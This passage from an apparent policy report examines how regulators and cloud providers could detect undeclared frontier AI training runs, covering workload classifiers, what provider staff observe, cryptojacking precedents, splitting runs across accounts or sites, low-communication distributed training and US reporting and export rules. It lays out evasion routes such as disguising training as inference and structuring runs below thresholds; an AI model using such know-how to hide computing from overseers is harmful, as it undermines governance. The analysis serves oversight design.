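Longer observation helps only if the inspector combines the results sensibly. Rahman and Tajdari's error rates apply to single 30-second windows, and an hour-long job spans 120 of them. If errors were independent and a single alarm triggered an investigation, about 98% of innocent jobs would be investigated within the hour. If the inspector instead required alarms in at least half of the windows, the rule would flag nearly all undisguised training and almost no innocent jobs.

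Errors are probably correlated over time, because an inference job that resembles training at noon will probably still resemble it at midnight. In the worst case, the same 3.06% of jobs would trigger alarms all day, and monitoring those jobs for longer would not clear any of them.

Kimpson and colleagues found good reason to expect such persistent errors. They simulated five loads that had a training-like rhythm but trained nothing, including a non-AI calculation and a service that received requests at regular intervals. Every classifier they tried flagged each load as training at least 97% of the time. Servers that only process prompts, and large batches of offline inference, may have a similar rhythm. Power management in some GPUs also produces one. An inspector could list the known sources at each site, but would need access to the site's hardware to do so.

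Checking sites instead of jobs reduces the number of alarms, because few sites have enough chips. With fifty sites and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each site every day, an inspector would get one about every 20 days. That would be easy to manage if real sites produced no more false alarms than the simulated ones.

The inspector can also choose how sensitive the classifier is, because Rahman and Tajdari's program gives a probability of training rather than a yes or no. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs. A cloud provider would probably prefer the opposite, because each false alarm could mean questioning a customer about lawful work.

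## Who inside a cloud provider would notice

A provider's staff learn about a large job through their ordinary work, whether or not anyone runs a classifier. Someone has to sell access to the 160,000 H100s that a run of Grok 4's size needs, find a site for them, connect them, replace the ones that break and send the bill. These people see how big the job is and how long it lasts. They usually cannot see the customer's code or data, and they know the job's purpose only from what the customer tells them.

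### From order to delivery

Sales and contract staff hear about a tenant's job first. They record the customer's name, the type and number of chips, the site, the dates and the price. Heim and colleagues found that providers also keep payment details and the IP addresses customers log in from. A customer can falsify much of the personal information, but not the size of the order. An order worth hundreds of millions of dollars would almost certainly need approval from senior managers.

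Sales staff may ask what the chips are for, but they can't verify the answer from the order alone. Heim and colleagues argue that a request for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network suggests large-scale training. This clue is weaker now than it was in 2024 because large inference services also need fast networks.

Capacity planners then look for a site with enough chips, power and network connections. Few sites are large enough, so the planners may have to move or delay other customers. They know the order's size and layout and how long the chips will be unavailable, but they don't need to know what the customer will run.

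Engineers may test the machines before handing them over. *Evolution of Aegis* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes such checks at Alibaba Cloud, which introduced them because more than 73% of training tasks were failing at startup. The checks cut restarts by 84%. They also give the provider a record of the machines it was about to deliver and their condition.

### While the job runs

On a shared service, the provider's own scheduler records every job. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba Cloud service with more than 40,000 GPUs that runs about 2,000 training tasks at a time. Customers run their code in containers, which package a program with the other software it needs. More than half of the containers last less than an hour, and the longest lasted 19 days. The largest tasks in the published data on lifetimes used 512 containers, or about 4,100 GPUs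 if each container had eight. A frontier run would stand out immediately on such a service, and would be too large to fit on it. Liu and colleagues note that professional customers can rent physical clusters instead.

Some schedulers also label jobs by purpose. NVIDIA's *Monitor Workloads by Category* describes a dashboard that sorts jobs into building, training and deploying models. The label depends on the type of job the user submitted, and an administrator can change which label each type receives. An inspector should therefore not treat this declared label as a measurement of what the job does.

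Network engineers have better evidence. According to *LLMPrism*, a typical record of network traffic includes each flow's start time, sender, receiver, size and duration, and the switches it passed through. On the Huawei Cloud platform in that study, engineers know which machines each tenant rents, but not how many jobs the tenant is running or which machines each job uses. The paper's tool infers both from the flows. It recognises neighbours in a pipeline because they send each other flows of equal size, while gradient exchanges produce flows of several sizes. The platform has used the tool since October 2024.

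Alibaba Cloud's network team cannot see its tenants' models either. Its monitoring system looks for regular bursts of traffic to work out which network paths a job depends on, then tests those paths for faults. Between March and August 2024, the system found 4,816 network failures, and 98.2% of its alarms were correct. A provider that used such a tool on a frontier run would probably see the gradient exchanges during ordinary fault-finding, even though neither company built its tool to look for forbidden training. Neither has published results for a job on 100,000 chips.

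Reliability engineers, who investigate crashes and slowdowns, examine the training job most closely. Dong and colleagues report that Alibaba's engineers search error logs from machines, network cards and switches, as well as the training job's own log. They also customised the collective communication library, the software through which GPUs exchange results. Their version counts the exchanges each GPU has started and finished, and a GPU whose count falls behind is probably faulty. Because the counts rise with every training step, the provider can also use them to follow the progress of a customer's run without changing the customer's code.

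When live readings do not identify a fault, engineers take the machines out of service and train a series of well-known models on them until one reproduces the failure. That model gives the engineers a hint about the kind of model the customer is training. In a few cases, none of the models reproduced the failure, and the engineers had to work closely with the customer to find the cause.

A frontier run would also keep the repair staff busy. One Alibaba cluster of roughly 10,000 GPUs had 100 to 230 critical failures a week. At that rate, a run on 160,000 GPUs would have 1,600 to 3,700 a week. At the rate Salpekar and colleagues measured at Meta, it would have about 900. Technicians know which machines broke and when, which gives them an idea of the cluster's size, but they learn little about its purpose because the same parts can fail during inference.

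### Storage, billing and the end of the job

The storage team can see how much data a customer writes and when, so it could notice a large model's checkpoints even if the customer had encrypted the files. Providers also measure how much data enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it.

The billing department knows how many chips the customer had and for how long. Heim and colleagues consider these records very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. The records are most informative when customers rent machines by the second or the hour, because a customer who reserves a cluster for months generally pays the same whether the chips are busy or idle.

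When a job ends on a shared service, the scheduler records the time and gives the chips to someone else. On a reserved cluster, the tenant may start another job or serve the finished model on the same chips, so planners and billing staff would see no change. Network engineers could still notice that the gradient exchanges had stopped.

### What narrows the provider's view

All this assumes that the provider runs most of the software beneath the customer's job. A tenant with a dedicated cluster often runs its own scheduler, so the provider has no list of jobs. Network records then matter more, because they can show which machines are working together.

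The provider also loses information when a customer rents bare metal, which is direct access to the machines. Cloud machines normally run a hypervisor, a program the provider controls, which divides one computer among several users. On bare metal the customer controls the whole computer, so the provider may need the customer's help to read how busy each chip is. Heim and colleagues point out that the provider can still measure the cluster from outside, for example by its power consumption and the traffic between machines.

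Dong and colleagues say that no customer is willing to let a training provider monitor or modify its code. Tools that need code changes get held up in negotiations between Alibaba's sales staff and its customers, so Alibaba customised the communication library, which customers can replace separately. But Alibaba has to maintain a version for every release of the library that customers use.

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted while the chips work on it. It can prevent the provider from reading a customer's code, data and model, even if the provider has full control of the hypervisor. But it does not hide the number of chips, their power draw, or the timing and volume of their traffic. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers might also use it to prove to inspectors particular facts about a job, such as the kind of data it trained on, without revealing anything else.

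A provider is likely to lose its view of a large tenant's individual jobs and software before it loses the physical evidence. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and learned that many already collect readings from clusters and machines to improve their services and understand customers' workloads.

### Illicit cryptocurrency mining

Cloud providers already look for one kind of disguised computing, cryptocurrency mining. Mining earns digital money by performing large amounts of calculation. It is most profitable when someone else pays for the computers, so some miners break into cloud accounts or open accounts under false names.

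Google searches for cryptocurrency-mining programs from its hypervisor. Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* announced a scanner that examines the memory of rented virtual machines without installing anything on them. The announcement cited a Google report in which 86% of compromised cloud machines had been used for mining. That figure measures how common the abuse was, not how much of it the scanner catches.

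Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes catching cryptocurrency miners from account activity. Its security engineers noticed the same attack techniques in several customers' accounts, a pattern no single customer could have seen. The attackers used stolen login details, checked how many machines each account was allowed to start, and were mining within 10 minutes of getting in.

When an intruder mines cryptocurrency on a cloud account, the account's owner is a victim who wants the provider to find the miner, but a tenant hiding a training run owns the account and has no reason to help. Google Cloud turns its scanner for mining software on automatically for organisations with its premium security service, but lets them turn it off. Recognising training software would also be much weaker evidence of wrongdoing. A mining program on a company's server is usually a sign of abuse, whereas a forbidden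 training run could use the same software as thousands of lawful ones.

Two criminal cases are closer to the problem, because the miners opened the accounts themselves. Charles Parks took more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers between January and August 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* describes how he told one provider that the machines were for a nonexistent online training company with a goal of 10,000 simultaneous students. The providers raised his account limits and, according to the department, agreed to defer some of the billing. Parks deflected their questions about suspicious usage and unpaid bills.

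The second case is a 2019 indictment, so its claims are allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* says that Ho Jun Jia opened accounts with the stolen identity of a Californian video-game developer and used them to mine cryptocurrency. The mining consumed more than $5 million of unpaid computing over a few months, and Ho was briefly one of AWS's largest users by data volume. The developer's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone discovered the fraud.

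In both cases the providers could see heavy use but had been misled about its purpose. A tenant who paid on time would probably face fewer questions. But training Grok 4 cost about 140 times as much as the computing Parks took. A provider seems very unlikely to commit that much hardware to a customer nobody there had met, so at that scale a false purpose seems much easier to maintain than a false identity.

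### What providers have learned about large customers

No provider appears to have published a case of a tenant concealing a frontier training run. The best-documented disputes about what a large customer was doing involve the Israeli government and concern surveillance and military use rather than training.

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported claims that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit such use. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review nine days after the report and hired a law firm and technical consultants. GeekWire reported that Microsoft had previously acknowledged it could not fully verify how the customer used its technology.

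The review confirmed parts of the story without opening the customer's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees that the investigators examined the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, and Microsoft disabled some services. Smith credited the Guardian with having sources whose information "we could not access".

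Records of size, location and services were therefore enough to support a specific accusation, but they do not seem to have prompted one. Similar records of a hidden training run could go unexamined at a provider for months until a leak or an inspector gave someone a reason to check them.

Google foresaw a similar problem before it signed a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes a confidential company report that predicted Google would have "very limited visibility" into how the customer used its software. Google expected the contract to bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027. The head of its cloud business was to approve the deal personally, so even approval by a senior executive did not depend on knowing what the customer would run.

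The contract also called for a team of Google employees with Israeli security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with the rest of the company. A few employees may therefore know something that their managers do not, which makes it harder to say whether the provider knows it. Google told The Intercept that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. Amazon, the other supplier, said it has no visibility into its customers' workloads, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

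### A company that trains in its own fleet

When the provider trains the model itself, it has no customer to protect from its engineers, who need detailed information to keep a large run going. Dong and colleagues contrast Alibaba with ByteDance, whose monitoring tool follows important sections of the training code as they run. They consider this suitable for companies that train models for their own use but impractical for a public cloud.

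Similar tools already cover very large clusters. *ARGUS* (2026) describes one for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs that records which calculations the GPUs perform and which functions the CPUs run. Its engineers have extended it to reinforcement learning and plan to cover inference. *EROICA* (2026) reports that another tool has been used for a year and a half to diagnose training problems on clusters of about 100,000 GPUs. Anyone with access to such data could tell a training run from a service for users without a classifier.

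Google's efficiency staff also see a lot about internal jobs. Wongpanich and colleagues break down their measurements by chip type, model architecture and whether the job is training or serving. A frontier training run described as inference would be in the wrong category in these statistics, and its behaviour would not match its label.

AI laboratories train models all the time, and staff expect some of the jobs to be enormous, so a company that wants to hide its own run has little reason to tell these teams that it is not training. It only has to hide that the run breaks a rule or is undeclared. An engineer may know the size of the run to within a few percent and still believe that the company has permission for it.

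### Who has to know

The table below estimates what people in each role would know about a training run as large as Grok 4's, based on the information they need for their work. The estimates assume that the tenant has lied to the provider about the run's purpose.

| Role | A tenant's run | The company's own run |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | Size and price; the stated purpose | At least one knows the real purpose |
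| Sales and contract staff | Size and dates; the stated purpose | Not involved |
| Capacity planners | Size, site and dates | Size, site and priority |
| Scheduler operators | Each job on a shared service; only the rental on a dedicated cluster | That it is a large training job |
| Network engineers | Which machines work together; probably that they are training | The same, with internal records to confirm it |
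| Reliability engineers | Probably that it is training; some clues to the design | That it is training, and much of the design |
| Repair technicians | Which machines fail | Which machines fail |
| Storage team | Volume and timing of data; possibly that it is training | That the job saves checkpoints |
| Billing and finance | Chip-hours and payments | Cost and the name of the project |
| Security and abuse team | Little, unless something raises an alarm | Little, unless something raises an alarm |
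| Model developers | Work for the tenant | What the model is, and how large |

If a tenant does the training, at least the provider's senior managers, sales staff, capacity planners and billing department must know that a very large job or rental exists, but none of them has to know that it is a training run. The network and reliability engineers are the most likely to find out, but they may not know what the customer told the sales staff. If the tenant said that the cluster would serve users, the provider would discover the lie only when someone compared the contract with the network records. Heim and colleagues propose making this comparison routine. A provider would collect declarations from customers with enough hardware for frontier training, check them against measurements and investigate the doubtful cases.

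In a company's own fleet, many more people must know about a large training run. The developers must also know what kind of model it will produce, and some manager must have given the project its chips. But the employees who run the job may never read the company's declarations to a regulator, and those who write the declarations may depend on others for the list of runs. Someone with access to both the scheduler's records and the declarations could most easily notice an omission. If the company let its engineers read the declarations, hundreds of people might spot a missing run.

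## Splitting a run across accounts, providers or sites

An engineer can find an undeclared run in a scheduler's records only if the records contain the whole run. A tenant could divide the run among several accounts or cloud companies, so that each provider sees a smaller job and each part falls below a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking a large sum into smaller transactions that banks don't have to report. They also use the term for disguising training as other work, which is the problem that workload classifiers address.

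### Parts in sequence and parts in parallel

A developer can split a run in sequence, training the model on one account for a while and then continuing on another from a saved copy, or checkpoint. Each part can be an ordinary synchronous run, so the split reduces efficiency very little. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward and affordable way to split a run. The timing of the jobs leaves evidence, because one large job ends and another of similar size begins. The developer also has to move the checkpoint between accounts, and a full checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model is about 14 terabytes.

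A run of Grok 4's size would have to be split into at least six parts to keep each below 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in a US executive order in force from 2023 to 2025. If the parts ran one after another over 90 days, each would still occupy about 160,000 H100s for two weeks. Few sites have that many chips, so the same capacity planners would probably receive several of the requests.

When the parts run in parallel, several accounts train copies of the model and regularly combine what the copies have learned. Each account needs fewer chips, but data has to pass between the accounts throughout the run. This leaves a trace of large two-way transfers, often at regular intervals, between customers who may have no obvious business with each other.

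### Adding the parts together

Seferis and Fist propose a check that relies on records most providers already keep. It assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that each knows who its customers are, and that the companies report large workloads to one another or to a central body. The reports could use identifiers instead of customers' names.

The check begins by comparing each workload with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A workload that exceeds all three counts as training, and a workload that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 total operations, a hundredth of the reporting limit, because small parts can add up to a large run. About 390 H100s running at their rated speed would reach it in a month.

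The check then adds up each customer's flagged workloads over every possible period. It combines those that followed one another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, an inspector examines the workloads more closely. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a frontier run below it would take at least three or four years, by which time the model would be out of date. A run of Grok 4's size would take three years on about 13,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

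This method's strength is that a run needs the same amount of computing however it is split or disguised, and fake activity adds to the total. But a large user-facing service also performs many operations on well-connected machines. One with 10,000 H100s would pass 10^26 operations in about four months at the chips' rated speed, so the check would flag large customers, most of them innocent. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because so few companies can afford frontier training.

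### What the hosts have to know

Someone has to distinguish training from inference to clear the innocent customers on that list. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the defence against structuring fails if tenants can disguise training from their hosts. Their classifier was hard to fool when training used several GPUs, but they tested at most eight, and each part of a split frontier run would probably use thousands.

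Each part of a split run may be lawful by itself, so a provider that correctly identifies a training job below the threshold has nothing to report until it learns of the other parts. Heim and colleagues consider linking the parts relatively straightforward when they all run in one provider's data centres, because the provider can combine its own records. Several providers would need a secure way to exchange commercially sensitive information about their customers' work, and the exchange may raise problems under competition law. Seferis and Fist expect the main obstacle to be political, since the providers answer to different governments.

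The proposed check runs separately for each customer identity, so it would not combine the usage of two accounts that belong to apparently unrelated companies. Its value therefore depends on how well providers identify their customers. Providers could find some such pairs by searching network traffic for large workloads that regularly exchange data, whoever owns them. Encryption would hide the content of these transfers but not their size, timing or direction. If the workloads ran on different providers' clouds, the providers would have to match what one sent with what the other received.

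Nobody appears to have tested this check on real cloud records. Seferis and Fist support it by reasoning from its assumptions, and they identify one case in which it would fail, which is if the parts of a run could train almost independently and exchange very little data. How close developers are to training this way depends on the cost of training across long distances.

### The cost of distance

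If two sites shared the conventional training of a trillion-parameter model, each would have to send the other its 2-terabyte gradient after every step. Over a business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second, each exchange would take about 27 minutes, compared with perhaps ten seconds for the step's calculations. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

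Distance between sites causes little delay, because light in a fibre-optic cable takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 24 milliseconds for 4,800 kilometres. The limit is how much data the link can carry, and a company with enough money can build one with more capacity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of 23 data centres along 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. It would carry 6 million gigabits a second between neighbouring sites, enough to synchronise a 72-trillion-parameter model in less than a quarter of a second. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

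Dedicated fibre makes multi-site training affordable for a hyperscaler, but installing it requires construction work and permits and leaves equipment at every site. A tenant who rents from several unwitting providers could hardly install it, so they would need a way to train over ordinary connections.

### Exchanging updates less often

The best-known way to reduce the traffic is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the same starting model for many steps. The sites then exchange the overall changes in their parameters, average them, and use the average to update the shared model.

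average traffic = size of the update ÷ (steps between exchanges × length of a step)

The original experiments used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, according to Epoch AI. At that interval, each site in the two-site, trillion-parameter example would send 2 terabytes every 83 minutes, an average of 3.2 gigabits a second. Over a 90-day run, each site would send about 3,000 terabytes. Newer versions compress the updates, which reduces the total, and spread them out over time, which makes the bursts smaller.

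Traffic of this volume would not stand out at a large site. If 80,000 H100s served users at the rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, they would send out about 8 gigabits a second. The traffic's destination is more informative than its volume, because a split run sends data to a few other clusters and receives about as much back, while a service sends data to many users.

A provider could still recognise the training inside each site. In the newest version of Google's DiLoCo, each group of chips runs a smaller form of conventional data-parallel training, so the chips within a group still exchange gradients at every step and produce the usual back-end traffic. As in Meta's newer design, however, the chips would not all halt and restart together after a failure.

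Reinforcement learning is easier to split than pretraining, because the chips that generate answers need only recent copies of the model and send back mostly text. In INTELLECT-2, a project by the company Prime Intellect, more than 800 machines generated answers to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Generation used about four times as much computing as the training itself. A provider hosting only the generating machines would see what looked like inference, except that new parameters would repeatedly arrive from elsewhere.

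### How much efficiency the split costs

The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so combining them gives a worse result than training a single model on the same data. Epoch AI finds that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the computing by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as one to match its result. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also finds that efficiency falls as the number of sites grows.

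The loss may be smaller for frontier models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites experiments in which DiLoCo worked better as models grew and in some settings outperformed conventional training. But *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cautions that most studies measured only how well models predicted text, not how well they performed on tasks after further training.

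Google has since tested this on models with 5 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on eight separate groups of chips with models trained conventionally. Their average scores were almost equal, at 64.1% and 64.4%. After both were given the same further training, the model trained on separate groups did better on a mathematics test (35.4% against 23.8%) and worse on a general knowledge test (18.6% against 21.4%). These results are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, because a model trained with a third less computing may score only slightly lower.

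### The largest demonstrations

Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. With their method, training was about as fast as with all the chips in one data centre. The conventional method was at least 10 to 20 times slower over the same links. They call this comparison somewhat contrived, because they had not reserved extra bandwidth as a company would for a real run. In simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, their method needed 0.84 gigabits a second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while the conventional method needed 198.

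Other developers have trained larger models over the public internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model whose participants could join or leave during training. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that about 20 participants took part, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. He thinks the model would have been pleasant to use in 2023 or 2024 but may seem old-fashioned in 2026.

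Every participant in that run needed enough memory for the whole model, which meant hardware costing about $50 an hour, according to *Orion-100B* by Macrocosmos, a developer of distributed training. Macrocosmos trained its own 100-billion-parameter model with participants using much cheaper hardware. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* gives the company's figures and calls the Macrocosmos run the largest of its kind. 0G, which promotes a competing framework called DiLoCoX, lists a 107-billion-parameter demonstration from 2025 and claims that DiLoCoX needs 357 times less communication than the conventional method.

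| Run | Parameters | Chips and places | Links | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Separate contributors | Internet | 7 minutes of exchange after every 38 minutes of training |
| Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Eight groups in four US regions | 2–5 gigabits a second | About the same speed as at one site |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 160 B200s, 20 participants | Internet | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
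| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 48 A100s, five US data centres | Internet | About 65% of the speed of centralised training |

The efficiency figures mostly describe speed and don't count any loss in how much the model learns per operation. Parameter counts are also a poor measure of scale. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its 48 chips, running at full rated speed, would need about a year to match the computing used for Covenant-72B.

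Rahman puts Covenant-72B's training compute at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and describes it as the largest published run of its type as of May 2026. Grok 4 used about 1,000 times more. Epoch AI found a similar gap at the end of 2025. The compute used in internet-based training was growing about 20-fold a year and that used in frontier training about fivefold, so internet-based training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that internet networks will gather enough chips for a frontier run this decade, but considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible.

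This gap mainly reflects how few chips the volunteers and small companies had. A hyperscaler or large AI developer already has enough chips, so the gap is weak evidence that such a company could not split a frontier run. It is uncertain whether the method would work well at that scale, because most careful measurements of its efficiency come from models with 16 billion parameters or fewer.

### One company's sites and unwitting hosts

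Large companies already train models openly across multiple buildings and sites. According to Epoch AI, Google split Gemini 2.5's training among several nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft plans a network for training across distant regions. In such cases the company and its network engineers know the sites are working together, so the run could be hidden only from outsiders.

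Splitting helps a provider hide its own run mainly because each site reveals less. If the provider divided a run of Grok 4's size among eight sites and needed 1.5 times as much computing, the run would take about 240,000 H100s in total, or 30,000 per site. That is 2% of Colossus 2, far below the shares at which Kimpson and colleagues tested their power-meter method. Many more sites could also hold a part of this size, so an inspector would have far more than fifty places to examine.

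Splitting could also let a run use scattered spare chips, which Douillard presents as an advantage of Google's method. In one test with a small model, temporarily increasing the number of groups from 4 to 16 shortened training by 38%. A provider could therefore assemble a large run without taking a whole cluster from a customer. But the provider's scheduler and network records would still cover every part, so splitting weakens an outsider's measurements much more than it weakens the company's internal evidence.

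No published demonstration has spread a frontier-scale training run across hosts that did not know about it. The training of Covenant-72B may come closest. Its participants knew they were training a shared model, but if they rented their chips, the cloud companies may not have known. Eight chips per participant would have attracted little attention, whereas a frontier run would need tens of thousands of chips at each of a few hosts, or thousands at each of many.

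### The odds of discovery

Splitting gives more people a chance to notice something. If the hosts act independently and each is equally likely to discover its part,

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − chance at each host)^(number of hosts)

If one host has a 10% chance of noticing a training run, splitting the run across eight hosts that each independently have a 10% chance of noticing their part raises the risk of detection to 57%. Splitting it across eight hosts lowers the risk only if each host's chance of noticing falls below about 1.3%. A fixed reporting threshold can cause such a drop, because a host reports a workload just above the threshold but not one just below it. Most of that advantage disappears if the hosts pool their records and add the parts together.

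*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are running, and that inspectors later check the snapshots on a random sample of chips. The paper proves that a developer cannot reduce the chance of detection by splitting a run across more chips for less time each. Suppose every chip saves a snapshot at random moments, on average once every 30 days. A run on 160,000 chips for 90 days would leave evidence on about 152,000 of them. The same run on twice as many chips for half as long would leave evidence on about 249,000. The proof assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the snapshots.

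A tenant who splits a run also has more to arrange and pay for. Each of the eight parts would cost about $90 million at the rental prices Epoch AI used for Grok 4, and would use about 15 times as many chips as the largest generative AI job in Alibaba's public records. Senior managers at each host would probably still want to know who the customer was. Smaller parts would attract less attention, but if the efficiency loss kept growing at the rate Epoch AI found, 100 of them would need about 2.5 times as much computing as a single run and cost about $1.2 billion in total. The tenant would also have to pose as 100 plausible customers, each with its own contract and payments.

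Rahman argues that more sites also require more staff and purchases, which give investigators more people to question and more records to examine. Investigators who find one part of the run can use the host's network records to trace the others, because the records show where the updates came from and went.

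## What cloud providers must know and report about large customers

Investigators can trace a training run through a cloud provider's records only if the provider kept the relevant records and the law gives investigators access to them. As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States, the European Union or China appears to require cloud providers in general to report that a customer is training a frontier model. Heim and colleagues proposed such a requirement in 2024, when the US government was preparing to introduce part of it.

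### The plan to use providers as intermediaries

Governments already make private companies do some checking for them. Airlines keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding to some people, and banks run similar checks to prevent money laundering. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers suit this role well. Far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can run a bank, and each typically serves several AI developers.

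"Governing Through the Cloud" proposes four roles for cloud providers. Providers would secure their customers' models against theft, which governments could require, as they do for data centres that hold health or defence data. They would record how much computing each customer used. They would verify customers' identities and check some of what customers tell regulators about their largest jobs. They would also enforce the rules by limiting or cutting off access to chips for customers that broke them or lacked a required licence.

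Reporting to the government would be a separate duty. In many cases, the provider would hold the information and release it only after finding a violation or receiving a warrant, but regulators could require a report on a large training run without waiting for either. The records would also help after an incident by connecting a model to the people who trained it.

A provider could learn much of what it must report about large customers without reading their data. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to determine a job's type, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much computing it consumed. Applying a rule based on a FLOP threshold requires little other information.

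In 2024, the claim about job types was mostly a prediction, and Heim and colleagues listed disguised workloads as an unsolved problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has since supported the prediction for undisguised workloads, but only on eight chips or fewer.

### The American reporting duty and its repeal

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any current or planned training run that would use more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report the location and capacity of any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second at one site, which is about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed.

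A training run the size of Grok 4's would have exceeded both limits, even in a company's own fleet. But the order set up no inspections and relied on companies to report truthfully. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

The order had also told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report some foreign customers. In January 2024, the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. Providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, ensure that their foreign resellers did the same, and tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. According to *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the government could have banned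 or restricted service to particular customers or whole countries. Commerce could also have inspected the providers' identification programmes.

This rule would have put the duty on the provider, but only for foreign customers. Heim and colleagues also wanted providers to have this duty, and proposed extending it to American customers with enough computing power for frontier training. Neither version is law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The identity checks rest on a January 2021 executive order, so repealing Biden's later order did not remove their legal basis.

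### Export controls on rented chips

For years, American export controls covered chips but not renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through a cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country.

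In January 2025, the Bureau also tried to control the finished model. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the parameters of unpublished models trained on more than 10^26 operations, according to King & Spalding, another law firm. If a foreign customer trained such a model on a cloud provider's chips and exported it without a licence, the provider could have been an accomplice. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes the resulting advice that providers ask customers whether they intended to export the model. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it has now formally removed the control on parameters.

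Also in May 2025, the Bureau warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider might require a licence if the supplier knew that the provider would train models for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This guidance depends on how the finished model will be used, which a provider cannot determine from hardware readings.

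A rule published in the Federal Register on January 15, 2026 attached conditions to some licences for exporting chips. The recipient must screen remote users, and the applicant must list any users that are located in China, Russia or six other places, or owned by companies based there. An independent laboratory must test the capabilities of the chips in every shipment, but the recipient screens users itself.

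The rule with the widest reach took effect on November 19, 2026. Its purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip exports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

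The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take more than 50 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. A Chinese company could not come close to a frontier run on rented American chips abroad without crossing the threshold.

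The rule also adds up the computing a customer gets from "linked" data centres (sites networked to work as one), which makes compute structuring harder. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity they provide to these customers from the rest. That would also make the customers' use easier to audit.

The threshold depends on the amount of computing, so a provider does not normally have to distinguish training from inference. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, and anyone relying on that exemption would presumably have to show what the chips were doing. That could be difficult, because training a recommender system resembles a frontier training run.

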